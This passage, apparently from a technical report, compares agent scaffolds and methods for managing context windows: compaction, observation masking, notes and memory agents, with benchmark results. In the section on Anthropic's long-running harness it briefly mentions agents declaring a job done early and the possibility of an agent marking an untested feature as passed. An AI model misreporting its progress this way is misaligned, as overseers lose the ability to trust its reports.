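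METR compared Claude Code with a plain ReAct loop using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. Triframe is a scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. METR recalculated the results many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

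METR looked for technical reasons why the products might have underperformed. It corrected some scoring errors and gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the result. Some of the remaining problems arose because the products are designed to work with a user. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more work "if you want", although there was no user to reply. METR also notes that its adaptations of the two products were still rough, and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in it.

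The result is stronger evidence against a very large advantage than against a moderate one. A commenter defending METR under the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* concedes that the confidence intervals are large and attributes most of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks. That choice matters less when two scaffolds attempt the same tasks.

In a broader comparison called Exgentic, Bandel and colleagues tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without adapting the designs to individual benchmarks. Rodionov reports that among the closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in overall performance than the choice of design. This is evidence that scaffolds matter less than models, though the design still mattered for any given model.

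### Why the results differ

A better scaffold can add ten points to a loop that wastes steps or hides errors, but there is less to fix in a loop that already works. Simplifying a scaffold can also help. Zhang and colleagues cite a case at Vercel, a web-hosting company, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

The fit between scaffold and task matters too. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent, which was made for programming tasks, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% with Claude Code and 45.9% with a standard scaffold. On METR's tasks, the same model did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct. The two Claude Code comparisons used different tasks and different simpler scaffolds, and either difference could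 explain the discrepancy.

Models differ in how much help they need. The SWE-agent team notes that developers now train models for agentic coding, whereas early models were good at little besides chat. A later section examines whether this makes scaffolds less useful. Comparing scaffolds on "the same model" can also be misleading, because a scaffold may use a second model for some steps. The team behind SWE-rebench, another coding benchmark, suggests that Claude Code's ranking with Claude Opus 4.5 may reflect its use of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for some actions.

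Some apparent effects of scaffolding are probably noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares four scaffolds with three models on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 points, but that is only four tasks. The difference between the best and worst scaffold was not significant for any one model. However, ReAct scored worst with all three models, which is more suggestive of a real effect than any single gap.

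A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without much effect on its total score. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed almost 30,000 attempts on nine benchmarks, with 54 model configurations and 13 scaffolds. They estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. These differences may cancel out in the total, so METR's overall result and the detailed effects in AgentSpec could both be true.

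Hardy and colleagues also show why larger benchmarks would not settle which model is best. They calculate the reliability of a ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as:

```
reliability = M / ( M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t·s) )
```

*M* is the variance due to lasting differences between models. *MT* is the variance from models being good at different tasks, and *MS* is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds. *E* is the remaining variance, *t* is the number of tasks and *s* is the number of scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but does not change *MS/s*. If *M* and *MS* are equal, a test with one scaffold cannot exceed a reliability of 0.5, however many tasks it has. Four scaffolds would raise the limit to 0.8.

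Even with infinitely many similar tasks, the estimated reliability for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. The estimates for individual benchmarks are uncertain because each had only two or three scaffolds. Rankings of complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Someone choosing an agent for tasks like those in the benchmark can rely on such a ranking without knowing whether the model or the scaffold accounts for the agent's performance.

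## Summarising the history when the context window fills

The loops in the previous section add every command and its output to the history, which grows until the agent finishes or the context window is full. Some tasks fill the window quickly. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare eight articles of about 41,000 tokens each. By the fifth call, the history held 335,000 tokens, and 96% of that was the text of the articles, which the agent had already taken notes on.

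Sonnet 4.6 could finish because its window holds a million tokens. With the 200,000-token window of earlier models, the provider would have refused the fourth call and the task would have stopped half done. Long histories are also expensive, because the model rereads the whole history at every step. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool outputs such as file listings and test logs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average step of a programming task.

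The third problem is context rot, the loss of accuracy as text accumulates, and the evidence from agents is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32.8% of tasks with its whole history and 35.6% when the scaffold removed old tool outputs. The context window's size limit probably doesn't explain the difference, because at about 1,400 tokens per step, the maximum of 250 steps would fill only a third of this model's million-token window. But the difference is within the margin of error, and with extra reasoning switched on, the same model did better with the whole history (40.4%) than without the old outputs (36.4%). Old text can distract an agent, but it can also contain information the agent still needs.

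### Compaction step by step

Compaction replaces the older part of the history with a summary so that the agent can continue the same task. In the ten-line program from the first section, it is one way to write the function `shorten`:

```
def shorten(history):
    if count_tokens(history) < 100_000:            # trigger
        return history
    summary = model(history + [summary_request])   # summary
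    return [history[0], summary] + history[-4:]    # task, summary, last two steps
```

Systems start summarising at different points. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives a default trigger of 100,000 tokens for compaction in a developer's own program. Inspect, model-testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), starts when the window is 90% full. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) summarise when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain.

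The trigger has to leave some room in the context window, because the model must read the history to summarise it. In a second run of the article task, He set the trigger at 180,000 tokens. The history stood at 169,000 when the agent opened four articles in one step, which took it to about 333,000 before the scaffold could react. A model with a 200,000-token window could not have read that history. A developer can also request a summary on demand. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this approach, which lets the agent keep working while the model writes the summary.

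The scaffold then adds a request for a summary to the end of the history. Anthropic's default request covers the task and its success criteria, the work done so far, discoveries, next steps, and any user preferences or promises that still matter. Discoveries include approaches that failed, so the agent doesn't try them again. *ReSum* (2025), a method for search agents, leaves out requests to list missing information or make a plan, since these could trap the agent in repeated self-checking. The summariser often suggested next steps anyway.

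Scaffolds usually keep some text word for word when they summarise the history. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the task instructions and the latest step. Li and colleagues keep the last two steps, and Lindenbauer and colleagues the last ten. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds the five files the agent opened most recently. A scaffold should also keep each command together with its output, or the model may see a result without knowing what produced it.

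The next call starts from the shortened history. In He's run, the summary was 2,783 tokens and the next call's input was only 5,635 tokens in total.

### A token budget for 200 steps

Suppose that an agent needs 200 steps and starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions. Each step adds 1,500 tokens, close to the rate in Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests. Of these, 1,260 are tool output and 240 are the agent's reasoning and commands. If the scaffold keeps everything, the last step reads 301,500 tokens, and the total over all steps is:

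```
200 × 3,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 199) = 30,450,000
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long requires almost four times as much reading.

Suppose the scaffold summarises at 100,000 tokens, writes a 3,000-token summary and keeps the last two steps. Each restart begins at 9,000 tokens, and the scaffold summarises after steps 65, 126 and 187. Including the three calls that write the summaries, the model reads 10.4 million tokens. A third option is observation masking, which replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder but keeps all the agent's reasoning and commands. The table's figures for this option are for a scaffold that masks all but the last ten outputs, and they exclude the few tokens in the placeholders.

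| Method | Largest input in one call | Total tokens read | Cost in full-price tokens, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 301,500 | 30.5 million | 3.3 million |
| Observation masking | 63,400 | 7.8 million | 3.4 million |
| Compaction | 100,500 | 10.4 million | 1.3 million |

The last column accounts for caching. Providers store their computations for the beginning of a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text, in some cases a tenth of the full price. A history that only grows gets almost the full benefit of this discount. Masking changes a line ten steps back at every call, so the model must reprocess the last ten steps at full price. In this example, that cancels the whole saving from masking. Compaction changes the earlier text only three times.

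The remedy is to remove old outputs less often and in larger batches. Anthropic's version of masking, called tool-result clearing, has a setting for the minimum number of tokens to remove each time. The budget also assumes that the agent needs 200 steps with either method, which isn't always true.

### Truncation, masking and clearing

Truncation, the crudest way to shorten a history, drops the oldest steps entirely. It limits the length without extra computation, but the agent loses its own reasoning along with the outputs, so it may repeat a search it has no record of. Even so, Lindenbauer and colleagues cite a study in which deleting whole steps was cheaper than summarising them and performed about as well.

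Masking and clearing leave a record of each command, so the agent can reopen a file it has already opened. This works well when the output is easy to fetch again but badly when the source is slow or has changed. By default, Anthropic's clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three latest results. Developers can exempt chosen tools. Neither method shortens the agent's own reasoning, so the history still grows, but more slowly.

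The number of results kept also sets a minimum input size. He ran the article task with clearing set to start at 30,000 tokens and keep four results, but the input stayed near 170,000 tokens because the four newest articles alone were that long. The agent finished in seven calls, two more than with the full history, after twice submitting an empty note. This was a single run, so the difference may have been chance.

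Summarising is the only one of these methods that can shorten everything, including reasoning and messages from the user. It needs an extra call to a model, and the quality of the summary depends on which details that model keeps.

### Masking against summaries on software tasks

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested whether summaries are worth this extra complexity. They ran SWE-agent on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with five model set-ups and a limit of 250 steps. The masking version kept the last ten outputs. The summary version condensed 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten in full. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

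| Model | Whole history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

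Masking was the cheapest method in four of the five set-ups. It also roughly halved the cost in four, the exception being Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose attempts were too short to benefit much. Agents solved more tasks with summaries than with masking in three set-ups, but by at most one percentage point, which is within the margins of error of three to four points.

Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but in their own results for Gemini with thinking, both methods do. Summaries lowered that agent's solve rate by nine percentage points, or 45 tasks. The capped reasoning budget in this set-up may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't show why the solve rate fell.

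Summaries also made some agents work longer. Gemini with thinking turned off averaged 52 steps with summaries, 50 with the whole history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. Generating the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost, partly because those calls could reuse little of the cache.

Combining masking and summaries worked better than either method alone. The scaffold masked old outputs from the start and summarised only after 43 steps had accumulated beyond the last ten. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the combination cost 7% less than masking and 11% less than summaries. It also solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks than the agent with the whole history, a difference of only about one task. When the researchers reused the settings of the separate methods, the combination cost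 more.

The right settings also depend on the scaffold. In OpenHands, another coding agent, a masking window of ten outputs drastically lowered performance, and masking performed as well as summarising only with a window of 58. Unlike SWE-agent, OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, so ten outputs may contain little useful information.

These results apply to programming tasks with long tool outputs, which favour masking. The models are also old, and the best of them solved 55% of the tasks, far fewer than the newest models in the previous section.

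### Anthropic's test of context editing

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced tool-result clearing, which it calls context editing, along with a memory tool that lets the model save notes in files outside the history (the subject of the next section). Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that, in an internal test on complex search tasks, clearing alone improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and clearing with the memory tool improved it by 39%. In a separate 100-step web-search test, clearing reduced token use by 84%.

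Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, the measure of performance, the baseline score or the variation between runs. The wording suggests that the improvements are relative. If so, a baseline of 40%, for example, would rise to about 52% with clearing and 56% with both tools, and the memory tool would raise the score with clearing alone by about 8%. Anthropic also doesn't report results for the memory tool without clearing or compare clearing with summaries.

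The baseline matters most in interpreting the 29% gain. In the 100-step test, clearing let agents finish work that would otherwise have failed because the window was full. If the same happened in the search test, much of the gain may come from avoiding the hard limit rather than from better use of the text in the window, and an agent with a larger window might gain much less.

### What summaries lose

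He searched the summary from the article task for six facts to see what it had left out. The summary contained all three main facts, such as the typical lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three obscure figures from the articles' appendices. The test covered only one summary and used a simple text search, which counts any "18" as the lifespan of 18 days. The result is still unsurprising, since the summary was about 120 times shorter than the history. A more specific request might have kept some of the figures. He suggests asking for every lifespan and effect size together with its organism.

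Whether such losses matter depends on the task. Comparing the articles required the main facts, but a programming task may depend on one file path or error message. Anthropic advises against compaction for tasks that need precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables. For this reason, the summariser in *Three Roles, One Model*, from the previous section, copies passwords and access tokens exactly.

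Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of summariser matters by keeping GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent on SWE-bench Verified and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. The agent solved 49.0% of tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own, and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, although each attempt involved only about one summary on average. Some of the gain may come from the summariser helping to solve the task as well as preserving details better, because a stronger model can also work out the cause of a bug and put it in the summary.

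Further summaries can make an error worse. At the second compaction, the model reads the first summary and the steps since then, but not the steps that the first summary replaced. Take the price column `prc` from the database in the first section, and suppose that an agent works out its units at step 20:

1. The history records that `prc` is in cents for electronics and in dollars for office products.
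2. The first summary shortens this to "`prc` is in cents".
3. The second summary turns it into an instruction: "divide `prc` by 100 to get dollars".
4. At step 150, the agent adds up the sales of office products, follows the instruction and gets a total a hundred times too small.

The query runs without an error message, so nothing prompts the agent to check. Masking would have kept the agent's earlier reasoning about the two units in the history.

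Even a small risk of losing a detail compounds over repeated summaries. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a detail, the detail has a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three summaries and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Real summaries keep some details more reliably than others, so the main goal probably survives much more often than this and a rarely used exception much less often.

A developer can look for such errors only if the summary is readable. In the compaction described in OpenAI's guide, the company's servers return an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning into the next call. Developers can pass this item on but cannot read it, so to run a check like He's, they would have to question the agent afterwards.

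### Models trained to compact their own history

Until 2025, most scaffolds relied on a carefully written prompt and a model with no special training in summarising its own work. *ReSum* was an early step beyond this. According to Li and colleagues, it trains the agent on attempts divided by summaries, so the agent can learn to continue from a summary, but it doesn't train the summariser.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) announced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI observed it working on single tasks for more than 24 hours. The model solved 77.9% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, but it also used a higher reasoning setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much the compaction training contributed.

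In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush describe how the code editor company Cursor trains its model, Composer, to summarise its own context. During training, as in use, the model writes a summary whenever the context reaches a fixed length. At the end of the task, the training process gives the same reward to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. Summaries that lead to successful attempts therefore become more likely, and those that lose important information become less likely.

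Cassano and Rush compared this with a request thousands of tokens long that listed nearly a dozen kinds of information to preserve. The trained model needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000, and compaction reduced performance by half as much. The result held on Cursor's internal benchmark when compaction was triggered at 40,000 and at 80,000 tokens. The trained model could also reuse its stored computations, unlike the separate summariser in *The Complexity Trap*.

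In one example, Composer worked for 170 steps to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor, and reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. The summary lists the files Composer had written, the errors it had fixed and a crash it still had to explain. One note, "PIC was required to avoid", is garbled. Composer had found that it needed to avoid PIC, a way of compiling code. The same section gives the exact compiler setting that turns PIC off, so Composer could still recover the meaning in the next window.

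When everything an agent writes is rewarded for the final result, a good summary can be penalised for a mistake the agent makes 50 steps later. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to text that came long before the end of the attempt, and by training a second network to estimate how promising each situation is. Their training raised GLM-4.7-Flash from 50.5% to 56.0% on a 200-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and from 13.5% to 20.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The larger GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 and 4.9 points respectively.

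Both versions of each model used compaction in these tests, so the training did more than extend the available context. But the training also gave the models extra practice at programming, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Li and colleagues have since used the method in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Jiang and colleagues judge each summary more directly. Their method, RECAP, compares what the model would do after reading the summary with what it would do after reading the original history:

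```
distortion = Σ KL( π(· | summary, later steps) ‖ π(· | original history, later steps) )
objective  = task success − λ × distortion
```

π gives the model's probabilities for the next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The sum covers every token the agent writes until the next summary or the end of the task, and λ sets the weight of this term relative to success. Training rewards summaries that cause little distortion. It also teaches the agent to act as it would with the original history when it has only the summary.

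Jiang and colleagues compared RECAP with training on task success alone, a better baseline than an untrained model. With Qwen3.5-4B and a 32,000-token limit, RECAP scored 4.6 points higher on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions (about seven of 150 questions), and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified (about 21 of 500 tasks). Agents trained with RECAP also used fewer tool calls and tokens. The advantage was greater with a 16,000-token limit, where an agent has to summarise more often.

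RECAP treats the model's behaviour with the original history as correct. That is reasonable at 32,000 tokens, but a history of several hundred thousand tokens may mislead the model, and a faithful summary would then preserve the mistake. The distortion term also covers behaviour only up to the next summary, so only the reward for task success favours keeping details that the agent doesn't need until after that.

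## Notes an agent writes for itself during a long task

With compaction, the model chooses what to keep only when the context window is nearly full, and has to sort through a hundred or more steps in one call. An agent that takes notes can record facts as it finds them, while the evidence is still in the window, and correct them later. The scaffold can also keep the notes word for word, however often it summarises the history. If the agent in the price-column example had noted at step 20 that `prc` is in cents for electronics only, the note would have preserved that detail through later summaries.

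The drawback is that the agent has to decide what to write before it knows what it will need. Designs also differ in how the notes get back into the model's input.

### Notepads, files and progress reports

A notepad is a block of text that the scaffold shows the model at every step. In the version that Asawa and colleagues tested in Continual Learning Bench, the model updates its notes at each turn, and the scaffold puts them at the start of the next step. In one task, the agent maps the transmitters in a radio band from a series of scans, each of which misses any transmitter that is silent at the time. Suppose the notepad lists a transmitter at 395.0 MHz, which appeared in two of the first six scans, and scan 7 shows signals only at 428.4 and 461.2 MHz. Using both the scan and the notepad, the agent reports all three transmitters, marks the one at 395.0 MHz as inactive, and updates its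 list. The scaffold then sends the new list along with scan 8. The agent never has to look anything up, but every line takes up space at every step, even when it is irrelevant.

Files that the agent opens on demand take up almost no space in its prompt until it opens them. In the database example, an agent might save the price conventions in a file called `electronics.md`, so that only the file name stays in the prompt. When the agent later needs the average price of headphones, it opens the file, the scaffold adds the contents to the history like any other tool output, and the agent divides by 100. The agent can keep far more text this way than in a notepad. But it has to recognise when it needs a file, and it has no reason to open this one if it assumes that prices are in dollars.

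Agents may seldom reread their notes. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) included a set-up in which the agent could recover text that the scaffold had removed from its history. The models rarely did so, and their accuracy didn't improve. However, agents might be more likely to open notes that they wrote on purpose.

A progress file carries a project from one session to the next, where each session starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes such a scaffold for building web applications. Compaction alone had not been enough. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to "build a clone of claude.ai", the agent tended to attempt everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session then had to guess what the unfinished code was for. Later in a project, a new session would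 sometimes see that many features worked and declare the job done. The new scaffold works as follows:

1. In the first session, a special prompt has the agent write a start-up script, a log called `claude-progress.txt` and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also saves the project in git, software that keeps every earlier version.
2. A later session reads the progress file and the git history, and picks one failing feature, such as a "New Chat" button that opens a fresh conversation.
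3. The agent builds the feature, goes through the test steps listed with it, and changes its `passes` entry from false to true.
4. The agent saves the code in git and adds an update to the progress file for the next session.

The list of failing features helps keep a session from stopping too early, and working on one feature at a time makes it less likely to leave half-finished code for the next session. According to notes on a 2026 conference talk by AI Engineer, the team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. An agent can still mark an untested feature in the JSON list as passed.

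Anthropic's evidence for this design is its experience with failed projects, not a controlled comparison. Some of the failures may be specific to one model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks prematurely as it approached its context limit, so the engineers had the scaffold reset the context. Anthropic warns that such assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated as models improve.

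*StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) tests a scaffold that keeps a similar project record. The agent records its current problem and hypothesis, its findings and decisions, the connections it discovers between parts of the program, and its unfinished work. The scaffold also maintains a short brief for the agent's next decisions. On five long software tasks, the average reward rose from 0.427 to 0.576. On ChainSWE, another programming test, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but the agent also broke more tests that had passed before. The notes may not account for all of the improvement, because the scaffold also searches for code that each change might affect and sometimes starts a separate session to look for overlooked evidence.

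### A notepad against the full history

Continual Learning Bench compares a notepad with the full-history baseline. The benchmark has six tasks, each a series of 12 to 120 related problems with a hidden pattern that the agent can discover as it goes. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's total score on each task, in the task's own units, with the gain over the reset run in brackets.

| Task | What the agent can learn | Full history | Notepad |
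|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring, 90 scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 36.6 (+16.8) | 36.0 (+16.2) |
| Bug fixing, 19 issues | The layout and test commands of two Python projects | 9.8 (+2.7) | 8.8 (+0.9) |
| Epidemiology, 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival | 0.76 (+0.19) | −0.78 (+0.80) |
| Database, 40 questions | Table names, units and other conventions | 15.0 (+8.5) | 11.0 (+3.7) |
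| Poker, 120 hands | The habits of three kinds of opponent | 339.9 (+23.2) | 115.4 (−201.6) |
| Sales forecasts, 12 years | Growth rates and the effect of prices | 10.0 (+4.8) | 10.1 (+5.8) |

Asawa and colleagues rescale each task's score so that 0 is GPT-5.4's score without memory and 100 is the maximum. They call the average across tasks the normalised reward. The normalised gain, defined earlier, compares each system with its own reset run. The next table gives both measures for the three models they tested with both kinds of memory. The scores are averages over five runs of each task, and the cost is for one run of all six tasks.

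| Model | Memory | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13.30 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did better with the full history, and Gemini did better with the notepad. Only Sonnet's difference is clearly larger than the margins of error. For GPT-5.4, the 95% intervals for the reward overlap slightly, since the full-history score has a margin of error of 9.1 points either way.

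Even for Sonnet, the gap between rewards of 22.3% and 3.5% overstates the harm from note-taking. The task totals imply that epidemiology alone accounts for about 11.5 of the 18.8 points. As an earlier section explained, the notepad version scored very badly on that task even with its memory wiped, so the notes it carried from one dataset to the next cannot have caused most of the difference.

Poker is better evidence against the notepad. With their memory wiped, both versions of Sonnet won about 317 times the minimum bet over the 120 hands. The full history raised this to 340, while the notepad reduced it to 115. The opponent's style changes four times during the series, for example from calling every bet to betting aggressively. An agent that follows a note about an earlier style could therefore lose money, whereas the full history also contains the latest hands. This is only a guess, because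 Asawa and colleagues don't trace the drop to particular notes. With GPT-5.4, the notepad hardly changed the winnings.

The notepad did best on sales forecasts, where it gave all three models a larger gain than the full history did. Each year the agent sees only the previous year's sales from one of three stores. The facts worth keeping are a few growth rates and price effects, which fit into a short note. The agent's files also survive from year to year in this task, so the notepad was not its only memory.

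A notepad doesn't always save money either. With Sonnet, it cut the combined cost of the five tasks other than epidemiology from $24.80 with the full history to $19.90. But it raised the cost of epidemiology from $5.60 to $11.60, which more than cancelled the saving.

Asawa and colleagues also tested systems with more elaborate memory. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which compacts its history automatically, gained 23.9% and cost $38.60. Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step, matched the gain of the full history with GPT-5.4 (20.2%) and cost about the same. ACE, which keeps a growing list of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80.

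Asawa and colleagues divided the gain into two parts to see what kind of learning each system was good at. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, such as the first hand against a new opponent, when the agent can rely only on earlier experience. Plasticity is the gain on the problems after that, once the agent has had some feedback. Sonnet with a notepad had the highest stability of all the systems but didn't adapt as well to new information. Sonnet with the full history and Claude Code adapted relatively fast. GPT-5.4 with the full history had almost no stability gain, so having the full history doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its older experience.

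An agent can have good notes and still do badly. In one epidemiology run, the agent reached the fifteenth dataset with notes from earlier studies about traits that this dataset didn't include. It decided that the 28 patient groups defined by such traits "don't apply here" and gave all of them the same three survival figures. It scored 0.005, about the same as if it had reported the study's overall average for everyone.

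The series in Continual Learning Bench are short enough that keeping the full history is practical. Notes should have a greater advantage in a project whose history is many times longer than the context window, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

### A scratchpad on tasks of up to several hours

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested note-taking within single tasks. They gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, which would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds. One was a plain ReAct loop. The other added a command for saving notes, `add_to_memory`, and included all the notes saved so far in the system prompt at every step.

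An agent that fails a two-hour task may still have done most of the work. Khanal and colleagues therefore split every task into three to six subtasks and gave partial credit with a measure they call the Graceful Degradation Score:

```
GDS = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn
```

Each *s* is 1 if the agent completed that subtask correctly and 0 if it didn't. The weights *w* reflect each subtask's importance and add up to 1. One task is to fix a program that sends too many queries to a database. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but corrupts the data and fails the tests scores 0.60.

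On tasks that would take a person half an hour or more, the scratchpad didn't raise any model's score. Khanal and colleagues count six models as doing worse and four as unchanged. Kimi K2.5 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, Mistral Small 3.2 from 0.71 to 0.58, Qwen3 30B from 0.36 to 0.28 and Mistral Nemo from 0.26 to 0.20. The average loss over all ten models was about 0.05.

The paper presents this under the heading "Memory Scaffolds Universally Hurt at Long Horizons", which its own table doesn't support, since it counts four models as unchanged. It also classifies a drop of 0.03 inconsistently, as neutral for DeepSeek V3 but harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B. If 0.03 counts as neutral for every model, the scratchpad hurt four models and left six unchanged. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences. In a pilot with 19 tasks, Mistral Nemo gained 0.05 from the scratchpad, but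 in the full study it lost 0.06.

Still, ten results with no improvement among them are evidence against this particular design. The notes may have failed to help because the ReAct loop already kept the conversation history in the prompt, so a note usually repeated something the model could still read. Each call to `add_to_memory` also used one of a limited number of steps, and the notes counted towards a limit of 120,000 input tokens per attempt. If the notes average 500 tokens over 40 steps, rereading them takes 20,000 tokens, a sixth of that limit. Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to this overhead, but a comparison of two scaffolds cannot separate it from other causes, such as distraction by irrelevant notes.

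The position of the notes also affects the price. In the ten-line program from the first section, the notes come before the running history, so changing one line of them loses the caching discount on the whole history. If the history is 50,000 tokens long and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, a single edit adds the cost of 45,000 full-price tokens. Placing the notes after the history avoids this.

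### A second model that decides when to give a reminder

Agents sometimes ignore a fact that is still in their context window, for example by retrying a command that has already failed or breaking a requirement while fixing something else. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "behavioral state decay". A longer window would not fix the problem, and an agent that overlooks a fact in its history may also overlook it in its notes. The paper proposes a Proactive Memory Agent, a second model that writes the notes and decides when the working agent needs to see them.

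In the main tests, the memory agent runs at every step of the task:

1. It reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of notes, called the memory bank.
2. It edits the bank with commands that save a fact, save the outcome of an attempt, delete an entry or update a private status report. The working agent never sees the status report, so the memory agent can keep its open questions there without distracting it.
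3. It either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next call or does nothing. The reminder is not a permanent part of the prompt.

In one customer-service test, a passenger claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the records listed a regular member. The working agent paid compensation based on the claim when it had no memory agent, whereas the memory agent, when present, reminded it to rely on the verified record.

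Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 37.6% to 45.9%, or seven more of 85 tasks. On τ²-Bench, a set of 278 customer-service conversations, it rose from 55.0% to 61.8%, or 19 more. When Opus 4.6 was also the working agent, it completed only two more tasks on Terminal-Bench and seven more on τ²-Bench. Each figure comes from one attempt per task, so these smaller improvements could easily be due to chance.

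They then removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using τ²-Bench with Sonnet 4.5 as the working agent. The three service domains differ in size, so the table also gives an average that weights each domain equally.

| Version | All 278 tasks | Average of three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 alone | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Full memory agent | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Whole memory bank shown at every step | 58.6% | 61.5% |
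| Reminder at every step | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| Reminders without a memory bank | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 62.1% |

The first alternative resembles an ordinary notepad, except that a stronger model writes it. It had the same kind of memory bank as the full system but scored about 2.6 points lower, which suggests that showing an agent all its notes distracts it as well as using more tokens. The gap is only about seven conversations, though, and the full system scored 61.8% in the main test and 61.2% here.

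The results without a memory bank fit the argument for notes less well. That version saw only recent messages, yet it achieved 5.8 of the full system's 6.2 points of improvement over all tasks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a stronger model check Sonnet's work at every step. The improvements were smaller when Opus filled both roles, which fits this explanation, although a stronger working agent may also forget less. The memory bank seems to make the improvement more consistent across domains. Reminders without it raised success in the telecom domain from 55.3% to 66.7% but lowered it in the airline domain from 68.0% to 62.0%, while the full system raised success in all three domains.

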